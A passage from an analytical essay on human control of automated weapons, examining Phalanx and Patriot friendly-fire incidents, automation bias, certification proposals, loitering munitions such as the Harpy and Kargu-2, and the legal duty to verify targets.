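4. Firing: the gun opens fire at about 3,600 metres, although its shells are effective only within about 1,500. The radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target, and the computer keeps correcting the aim to bring the two together.
5. Assessment: the computer checks whether the shells have destroyed the target, stops firing, and turns to the next threat.

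A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 18 seconds to get from the ranking distance to the firing distance. A supervisor has only that long to notice a mistake and stop the first burst. Naval Gazing, a naval history website, gives shorter distances, which would leave about 12 seconds. A missile at twice the speed of sound would leave less than half as much time with either set of distances.

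### What the developer fixed and what the crew sets

The developer designed nearly everything in those five steps, including the limits on speed and path, the ranking of threats, the correction of aim and the rule for ceasing fire. The limits, whose exact values are not public, make up the gun's target profile. This profile describes how an object moves and contains nothing about who owns it or who is on board.

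The crew makes fewer and broader choices. It sets the gun to off, standby, manual or automatic mode. In manual mode the computer still finds the threat and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire the gun. The ship's officers also decide where the ship goes and can work out with other commanders which friendly ships and aircraft will be nearby.

These choices make it hard to say what "authorising" a shot means. Bode and Watts quote a 2014 written answer in which Lord Astor, a junior British defence minister, stated that a person assesses every target in British operations and, in nearly all cases, also acquires it. He gave the Phalanx as an example of the few systems that acquire targets automatically, but added that even then "a human is required to authorise weapons release". In automatic mode, a person can authorise only the mode itself, not each burst.

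### Why the developer's rules can do so much at sea

An anti-ship missile a few kilometres away and heading for the ship is a lawful target on any day of a war, unlike the army lorry, which was a lawful target only on some days. A radar can measure the missile's speed and path, which are nearly all anyone needs to know. The developer can therefore decide years in advance that such a missile is a lawful target, whereas for most targets someone has to make that judgement at the time.

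The profile would still be dangerous if many harmless things moved that way, but few do on the open sea. Fishing boats are slow, and an airliner at cruising height is beyond the gun's reach. The gun's range and ammunition also limit the damage it can do. Its shells travel at most about 5.5 kilometres, and NavWeaps' figures imply that the early version would empty its 989-round magazine in about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

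The developers also knew what conditions they were designing for. In 1975 the US Navy put a prototype on an old destroyer hulk and fired several kinds of missile at it, and the gun destroyed them all. Two years later, in trials on another ship, it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. Few weapons come closer to meeting the tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand what the weapon will do in the setting where it is used.

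The crew's ability to switch the gun off is a limited safeguard. The ICRC's report on a 2016 expert meeting, also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that operators of such guns may be able to deactivate them "following a malfunction or an unintended attack". With 12 to 18 seconds available, an operator is more likely to prevent a second burst than the first. Requiring a person to approve each shot could also leave the ship undefended. An article in War on the Rocks gives ship self-defence as an example of a task that can go worse with a human in the loop.

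### USS *Jarrett* and USS *Missouri*, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American and British warships were shelling the Iraqi-occupied island of Faylakah. Iraqi forces on the shore fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down. During the engagement, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The frigate USS *Jarrett* was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship. One went through a guest cabin and the others bounced off. Nobody was hurt.

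It is uncertain whether the software followed its rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* states that the gun "malfunctioned", but gives no cause beyond "for some reason". A drifting cloud should not pass a test meant for fast objects, so there may well have been a fault. According to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace for Incoming Missiles in Intense Desert Storm Video*, *Missouri*'s crew had switched its four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, and they did not fire. This is weak evidence of a fault on *Jarrett*, because chaff moving away from one ship may have been moving towards the other. The radar readings may also have fallen within the stored limits, in which case the software worked as written and "malfunctioned" means only that the result was unwanted.

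Neither explanation supports the argument from programming. McFarland claims that software determines everything a weapon does except when it malfunctions, so his argument would not cover a burst caused by a fault. If there was no fault, the developers had unintentionally written a rule that covered a friendly ship's chaff.

Everyone involved had acted reasonably. *Jarrett*'s crew had its gun in automatic mode during a missile attack, *Missouri*'s crew released a standard countermeasure, and the ships were close together because they were bombarding the same island. These actions were dangerous in combination because they put a cloud of chaff in the air and a battleship within reach of *Jarrett*'s shells. The damage was limited because *Missouri* was beyond the gun's effective range and the rounds had lost most of their energy when they arrived, not because of anything the software or the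 crew did.

### The *Yugiri* and the American A-6, 1996

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* was taking part in a large naval exercise well west of Hawaii. An American A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target past the ship for its Phalanx to shoot at. The crew was to identify the jet first, then find the target behind it and open fire, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Instead the gun locked on to the jet and shot it down. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes.

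Officials first suspected a mechanical fault, but in October a Japanese Defense Agency investigation blamed two officers, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had ordered the ship to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had failed to notice the mistake.

Here the software probably followed its rules. The jet was flying at 340 knots and 700 feet, and the Phalanx is built to hit aircraft as well as missiles. A profile based on speed and path would not identify the jet as something the gun must not hit. The organisers had made the target from radar-reflecting material to help the gun lock on to it, but the gun still locked on to the jet.

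The plan therefore relied on timing, and how much time the crew had depended on the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. At 340 knots, the longer cable would have put the target some 23 seconds behind the jet. The shorter one would have put it little more than half a second behind, leaving almost no margin for error even with a well-timed order.

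This accident counts against the view that a human decision at the moment of firing is enough for control, because someone gave the order to fire and that order was the mistake. It also shows how much the gun's safety at sea depends on keeping friendly aircraft away from it. The exercise deliberately sent one past the gun, so the aircraft's safety depended on an officer's timing instead of distance. A later version of the Phalanx has cameras and control stations which, according to *Last line of defense* by its maker, RTX, let operators identify a target by sight before the gun engages it. The crew can use the cameras to see whose aircraft it is, which they cannot tell from its speed and path.

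### What the setting contributes

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted that the Phalanx seems to be under meaningful human control. Its reasons, which Bode and Watts quote from a 2020 paper, are that such systems work within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, target munitions and not people, and can be overridden. The controlled environment is the strongest of these reasons. The claim about targets isn't quite right, because a Phalanx has hit an A-6 with two men aboard, and the override does little to prevent a first burst.

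Bode and Watts are less satisfied, arguing that automation has turned the operators of air-defence weapons from active controllers into passive supervisors with too little time and information to question what the computer does. In their view, meaningful control requires operators who understand how the system picks targets, know the situation around them, and can scrutinise a particular choice. A Phalanx crew in automatic mode can meet the first two requirements but hardly the third. However, the accidents that Bode and Watts examine in detail involved longer-range missile systems, which can reach aircraft many kilometres away. A crew with a short-range gun on an empty sea can do most of its scrutiny before switching to automatic, by checking that nothing nearby could be mistaken for a missile.

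In 2005 the US Army began using Phalanx guns in Iraq to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells, as part of a system called C-RAM. The basic method was the same as at sea, but on land the gun's shells could fall on people, and the sky held friendly and civilian aircraft. The Army switched to shells that destroy themselves in flight. Operators supply the computer with up-to-date flight paths, which it uses to work out zones where the gun may fire, and a commander decides when to activate the system and can shut it down. These precautions replaced much of the protection that an empty sky and open water had provided at sea. An American official told the ICRC's meeting in 2016 that C-RAM had intercepted missiles and mortar shells in hundreds of attacks, and a speaker there said that nobody had reported any collateral damage in 11 years. Both claims came from people presenting the system.

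An override may not be necessary if the setting is narrow enough. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that was anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at hostile ones. Nobody supervised it after activation. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low because of one safeguard in the software, which ignored surface ships, and two outside it: there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

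The Phalanx depends most on the condition that almost nothing except an attacker flies fast and low towards a warship. When that condition fails, the gun's short range limits the harm. If crews wait for a threat before switching to automatic, as *Missouri*'s did, there is also less time in which something harmless could match the target profile. All of this depends on people continuing to check that the area around the ship is as empty as the rules assume, and a navy's own aircraft can quickly fill it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at friendly jets over the Red Sea and hit one of them. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had been treating a friendly contact as an incoming anti-ship missile. The cruiser fired long-range missiles rather than a Phalanx, but the sky above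 it was crowded even though it was in open water, as the sky had been for the Patriot missile batteries that went to war in Iraq in 2003.

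## The Patriot missile battery in 2003: fixed rules in a crowded sky

The Patriot is an American air-defence system, built by Raytheon, that fires guided missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. A Patriot can bring down an aircraft well beyond the few kilometres that a ship's Phalanx gun can reach, and the Patriot's crew may never see the aircraft.

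During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and four other countries deployed about 60 Patriot units. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, their task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. They fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as a probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

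### An automatic mode from another kind of war

A Patriot's radar tracks an object, and its software classifies the object by its movement and other features. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars*. One of the contractor's engineers told him that they had adapted the firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and in a nuclear war almost any mistake would have done less harm than a delay. The Patriot works much lower, where the traffic is mixed. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, found its rules too "brittle" for use against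 aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles left operators too little time to work through each step themselves, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no disaster followed, and the Army came to trust the mode.

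### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 am local time, an RAF Tornado with a crew of two was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry's findings, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected the aircraft. The Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them.

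The software had applied its rule correctly. It recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. The developers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available around the world, which made the criteria "very broad", and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

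One of the criteria was the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, which is encrypted, was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes into its computer. The codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, but the board still held that their absence made the accident more likely.

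The crew had about a minute to decide. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew launched, and the missile killed both men on board the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

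The American investigation focused on the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF signals. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure. Both inquiries found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement. But a silent transponder was dangerous only because the developers' rule counted silence as a sign of a missile. Silence is good evidence of an enemy if friendly aircraft nearly always answer, but they did not. The Defense Science Board reported that IFF Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war and in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

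### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, batteries could stay in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the software could choose a target but could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," wanting the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile was a new type that uses its own seeker to find a target in the last part of its flight. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

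There are conflicting accounts of this shootdown. Central Command said in a published summary, covered in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. It did not explain how the mistake happened. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and doubts that they ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a mechanism that fits parts of both accounts. When Patriot radars stood close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile that did not exist.

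An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said of the soldiers, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," in a newspaper report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

### Where the intent was lost

Nobody intended to shoot down a coalition aircraft. The developers fixed the classification criteria, the logic of automatic mode, and what happened when a launcher went from standby to ready. The commanders chose the batteries' positions, the mode, the rules of engagement and, later, the standby arrangement. The surroundings determined which aircraft crossed a radar's view and on what path, whether their transponders answered, and how neighbouring radars interfered with each other.

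In the Tornado case, the mismatch between what the developers intended and what the system targeted arose when they wrote the target profile. They meant it to cover anti-radiation missiles, but it covered anything that moved roughly like one of the world's anti-radiation missiles and did not answer a radio signal. A firm that doesn't know which enemy its customer will fight has good reason to write a broad profile, but then someone has to narrow it before each war. Ding suggests that if Raytheon had involved soldiers earlier in development, it might have learned that they needed criteria they could adapt to the local threat.

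The traffic also didn't suit the design. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's largely automatic operation appropriate for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for one, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In an attack by 900 missiles with the same friendly traffic, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. With the same software, a crew that trusted every alarm would almost always be right in the heavier attack, but in the 2003 traffic nearly a third of the targets it fired at would be friendly aircraft.

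The developers had misjudged how the Patriot would be used before. In 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot failed to intercept it. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Ding writes that specialists knew of the error and had a patch, but did not give it priority because they thought anyone was unlikely to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

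In the F/A-18 case, no single rule was as obviously at fault. Standby held the launchers back as intended, automatic mode fired at what the software had classified as a ballistic missile, and the seeker steered towards the object it found. The soldiers followed the order to make the launchers ready, but because this took the launchers off standby while the system was in automatic mode, it was also an order to fire.

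The Tornado case is a problem for McFarland's claim that software determines what a weapon does unless something malfunctions. The classification software did not malfunction when it labelled the Tornado a missile, and people had written every criterion it used. If writing a weapon's rules amounted to controlling it, the Tornado's destruction would count as a controlled outcome. Under McFarland's stricter standard, people may use such a weapon only as far as they can show that it works within their constraints. That standard would have ruled out the way the Army was using the Patriot.

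Fixed rules did help afterwards, because the British board could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes this point about older systems such as the Patriot, whose if-then code lets engineers trace why an input produced an output. But investigators could trace causes only as far as the records allowed, and the Defense Science Board often lacked the data to establish them exactly.

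### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways the operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to stop it. Tight coupling calls for central authority and fixed procedures, because small faults spread fast, while complexity calls for people on the spot who understand the system and are free to improvise. An organisation can't fully provide both. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

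The F/A-18 shootdown fits this account well. Interference between radars, a workaround only days old, an ambiguous order and a missile seeker with no target to find combined within a very short time. The workaround was a safety measure, but it also gave people one more setting to keep track of.

The Tornado fits less well, because people already knew about much of what went wrong. Ding cites the military analyst Paul Scharre, who reports that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor told its operators about it in training. Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The Pentagon fixes the requirements at the start and doesn't involve the soldiers who will use the system until the final tests, when changing the design is too slow and expensive. The tight coupling was also partly a choice, since the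 crew had a minute but its training discouraged using all of it, because a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar.

Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense, yet he says he foresaw them. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the risks of automating air defence, and years later a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". These claims are compatible because Hawley thinks specialists can predict what kinds of error will occur but not when. But if people can predict a kind of error, they can often do something about it. Perrow's theory explains why some accident with the Patriot was likely, but it is a poor excuse for one that testers had already warned about.

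### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. It can lead them to act on a false alarm, or to miss a real problem because the computer did not flag it. In the 2003 shootdowns, people acted on false alarms.

Long quiet periods encourage this bias. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who mostly watch a machine lose practice at doing its job, and are slower to notice a fault and take over. The Army made the problem worse after 1991 by cutting training and assigning less experienced crews to the system. It trained them largely through drills with set answers, so they handled unfamiliar situations as poorly as the software did.

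Bias may not fully explain why the crew shot down the Tornado. Bode and Huelss (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, point out that the Patriot's operators lacked the information they needed to doubt the system. Their screen showed a missile, they had received no answer to the IFF signal, and they had no direct line to anyone who could see more. Even a perfectly alert crew might have fired. Eliminating bias would have helped only if the crew had also had better information or permission to wait.

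By the usual definition, the Patriot crew was in the loop when it shot down the Tornado, because a person decided to launch. With the F/A-18, a person's order released the missile, and the Army's board thought that he could still have aborted it. Human involvement did not save either aircraft. Scharre, in Breaking Defense, calls such an arrangement "the illusion of human judgment". Hawley writes that air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but that nobody has clearly defined this requirement and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

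The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new displays, software and training to match. Hawley doubts that this will be enough, because people are bad at watching for rare faults. The Army started teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that the same kinds of mistake still turned up in operational tests, particularly when events didn't go as planned. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force tightened central control by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The Patriots fired at no more friendly aircraft. It was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because one would often have arrived before permission did.

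### Cummings's reply: certify the weapon

If people supervise this badly, supervision may be the wrong thing to demand. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, argues this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She considers meaningful human control an ill-defined and often illusory standard, and proposes "meaningful human certification" instead.

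One of Cummings's main examples is a shootdown in which people identified the target themselves. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq saw two helicopters and took them for Iraqi Hinds. They were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, British, French and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel. The F-15s shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the colleague on board who was talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation found 130 contributing human errors. Cummings blames such mistakes on time pressure, incomplete information and psychological bias, and doubts that a decision made under those conditions counts as meaningful control.

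People still bring down friendly aircraft by mistake. Sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had probably shot down three American jets in March 2026, though all six aviators survived (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 that December. The US Navy's investigation of the 2024 shootdown by the USS *Gettysburg* blamed rushed training and failed equipment, among other causes (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025), and found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose).

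Cummings wants certification at two levels. A senior decision-maker, with time and advice, would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Separately, the manufacturer and the military would have to prove through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify such targets better than people can in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she judged that weapons using machine learning to recognise moving targets did not meet it, and that people should keep identifying those targets for the time being. She also wants to end the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause battlefield accidents. Official inquiries seldom examine the manufacturer's role. Ding notes that the Pentagon's 153-page report on the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot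 down an Iranian airliner in 1988, never mentions the company that built the ship's combat system.

The examples show that people make terrible mistakes, but not that software makes fewer. Showing that would require comparing their error rates under the same conditions. The Black Hawk case also resembles the Tornado case, because in both, someone else in the coalition knew that the aircraft was friendly, but the information did not reach whoever was about to fire. A certified weapon in place of the F-15s would have lacked that information too, unless the certifiers had also tested the communications.

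### What a certificate would have had to cover

Cummings's proposal concerns offensive weapons, but the Patriot is a good test of it because its rules were fixed and engineers could examine them. Ordinary trials would probably have missed the problem. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, so testers who sent 1,000 typical flights past the batteries would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a single error. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 20,000, they would have needed about 60,000 flights without a mistake.

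Testers can do much better by deliberately looking for failures. To catch the fault that killed the Tornado's crew, they needed to fly a friendly aircraft towards a battery, on a normal approach to an air base, with its transponder off. They also needed to test the battery's crew along with the software, with no codes loaded and no link to headquarters, to see what the crew did in the minute it had to decide. To catch the F/A-18's ghost track, they needed to place several batteries close together, let their radars follow the same aircraft, and find out what the interceptor's seeker would do if there was no incoming missile when it arrived.

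Even this would not have covered the standby arrangement, which commanders improvised during the war. People were operating the system differently by April 2003, so a certificate issued in 2002 would have been out of date. Certifiers would have had to test the new procedure before anyone relied on it, by ordering a launcher to ready while a false track was on the screen. That is hard to do during a war, although a simulator might have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

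The pass mark matters as much as the tests. The Patriot easily outperforms people at intercepting ballistic missiles, which no one can do by hand, so a certifier who averaged its performance over the whole war might have passed it. It needed a separate pass mark for telling friendly aircraft from missiles. The certifier would also have needed the power to refuse approval, because testers had already found that the Patriot could confuse the two and the Army fielded it anyway.

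A sensible certificate would have set conditions, perhaps allowing crews to act on the software's classification of an anti-radiation missile only if they had current IFF codes and a working link to headquarters. On the night of 23 March the battery had no Mode 1 codes and only a radio relay, so the certificate would not have applied. Someone there would still have had to recognise this and tell the crew to hold its fire.

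## Loitering munitions: when the weapon finds its target after launch

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It flies to an area, circles there while its sensors search for a target, and destroys itself by diving into whatever it attacks. A Patriot crew sees its target on a screen before launching a missile, but a commander may launch a loitering munition without knowing where the target is, or even whether there is one.

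Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, place these weapons between missiles and drones. A homing missile also steers itself, but it has very little time or space to search. A large armed drone can search for much longer, but it fires missiles and then flies home. Small loitering munitions are fairly cheap. An American Switchblade 300 probably costs about $50,000, while a Hellfire missile costs about $140,000 and the Reaper drone that fires it can cost $32 million. An infantry platoon can therefore have its own, and an army can launch many at once.

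### How the Harpy finds a radar

The Israeli military developed the Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has since sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how it works, largely from the manufacturer's account:

1. Before launch, people load a library of the radio signatures of hostile air-defence radars and set the area to search.
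2. The Harpy flies to the area and circles, while its seeker listens for radar emissions.
3. The software compares each emission with the library.
4. If the match is close enough, the Harpy dives on the source. Nobody has to confirm the target.
5. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

Bode and Watts, drawing on IAI's own material, give its endurance as nine hours, while a source that Sari cites gives two and a half hours of searching. The figures may describe different versions.

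The developer designed the Harpy's seeker, its matching method and its rule for breaking off an attack. Before launch, designers and military users together also set the contents of the library and how closely a signal had to match them. The commander chose the area and the time. Nobody on the attacking side knew which radar the Harpy would strike, where that radar would be, or who would be beside it. Those outcomes depended on conditions in the area, including the actions of the enemy's radar crew, who expose themselves to attack when they switch on their radar.

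Suppose the Harpy destroys an air-defence radar standing alone on a hill. The commander didn't know about that radar, so she can't have intended to hit it specifically, but she did intend to destroy any hostile radar in the area. Wood would therefore call the Harpy a will-extending weapon, like one that a soldier sends to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square. Such a general intention is real, but it covers only what its description mentions, and "any hostile radar in the area" doesn't mention anything else that may be on the hill.

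Radars suit fixed rules unusually well. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts military radars, tanks and warships among "military objectives by nature" because their contribution to the fighting varies little from day to day. An air-defence radar is also worth attacking because it emits signals, whereas an army lorry's heat is incidental to its military use. A developer can therefore settle much of the legal question years before the weapon is used.

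However, if the library describes a model of radar, it will match every radar of that model, including one that a neutral neighbour bought from the same manufacturer. The commander has to set a search area that excludes such radars, because the software will treat them as targets.

### What manufacturers say their weapons do

It is unclear whether any army has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode. Public information about newer loitering munitions is also limited. Bode, of the University of Southern Denmark, and Watts, of Royal Holloway, University of London, collected what they could from open sources, including manufacturers' promotional material. Their catalogue covers 24 models, which at least 16 states have acquired, and records which steps in flying and targeting each model can automate. They also studied how armies used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

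Manufacturers generally advertise these weapons as having a human in the loop. An operator watches a video feed, approves the strike, and can often call it off, for instance if a civilian walks into view. A weapon used like this is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person still decides on each target. But Bode and Watts conclude that many models have a "latent" ability to identify, track and strike targets without approval. If they are right, an army could start using these models without human approval of each strike, and without buying anything new.

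The catalogue also shows that the targets have changed since the Harpy. Fourteen of the 24 models are designed for use against people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. The models for use against people and armoured vehicles can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two models, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, so most of the automation they describe doesn't depend on artificial intelligence.

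Brochures are better evidence of what firms want to sell than of what soldiers do. Manufacturers have reason to stress the human operator to reassure governments, but also to hint that the weapon will still work when the enemy jams its radio link. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the lack of data limits what anyone can say about the quality of human control, and they ask states to publish more. Their figures are good evidence that the market has moved towards weapons for attacking people and for use in cities, but much weaker evidence that people have already lost control of particular strikes.

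Their comparison of loitering munitions to inaccurate explosive weapons also needs qualifying. They make it because, at launch, a strike might land anywhere within the weapon's range. For a range of 50 kilometres, that is a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres. However, an inaccurate rocket lands more or less at random around its aiming point, while a loitering munition hits something that matched its target profile. The danger to civilians depends on what else in the circle matches that profile and on who is near anything that matches.

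### Libya and Ukraine

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that it had been used against retreating forces a year earlier. The panel said the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

This is evidence that the weapon was in Libya and that UN investigators thought it could find targets for itself after launch. But the phrase describes a capability, and does not establish that the Kargu-2 was selecting its own targets in any particular strike. The weapon can also run under an operator's supervision, so to show that software chose the target, an investigator would need to know which mode the weapon was in and whether anyone approved the target. Sari adds that, even at face value, the panel's account does not show that the weapon developed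 and validated a target entirely on board. Two years after the panel reported, Bode and Watts still judged that the autonomous abilities of loitering munitions appeared to be only latent.

Claims about Ukraine raise the same difficulty. Bode and Watts quote Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, who said in October 2022 that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Those words could describe a drone that flies a set route to fixed coordinates, one that follows a vehicle a pilot has chosen, or one that searches a road and picks out a vehicle itself. Only the last selects a target. Suppose a pilot marks a tank on the video feed, jamming then cuts the signal, and software steers the drone for the final few hundred metres. Nobody is controlling the drone when it hits, but the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes this kind of "locking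 on" because a person has already chosen the target.

More recent statements do not settle how often drones go further than this. According to *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), a news report on the International Center for Transitional Justice's website, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons by late August 2026. Yet the ICRC had written earlier that year that armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC's definition is broad enough to include mines and ship-defence guns, and the news report was presumably using a narrower one. Under the broad definition, autonomous weapons have long been used in battle, but that does not show whether drones in Ukraine are choosing individual vehicles or soldiers, and the officer's remark is too vague to settle the question.

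### The duty to verify a target

The law does not use the word "autonomous", but it does regulate how an attacker picks a target. Under the rule on precautions, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, attackers must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is a military objective and that nothing else in the Protocol protects it. Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, divides this duty into four parts. For a commander who wants to bomb a suspected radar site, they might look like this:

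1. Gathering information. She obtains intercepted signals and an aerial photograph.
2. Assessing its reliability. She checks that the photograph is from this morning and not from last month.
3. Legal characterisation. She decides that an enemy air-defence radar is a military objective.
4. Individuation. Just before the attack, someone confirms that the object in the bombsight is the object in the photograph.

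"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including both military and humanitarian considerations, so the attacker must make a proper effort but need not be right every time. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful, France's requires reasonable certainty, and Britain's gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". A person can work with these phrases, but for software somebody has to turn them into a number that the treaty doesn't supply.

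The duty to verify targets also continues until the attack. Britain's manual tells commanders to keep reviewing target lists as circumstances change, and Denmark's and Norway's manuals say that verification does not end when a target is put on an approved list.

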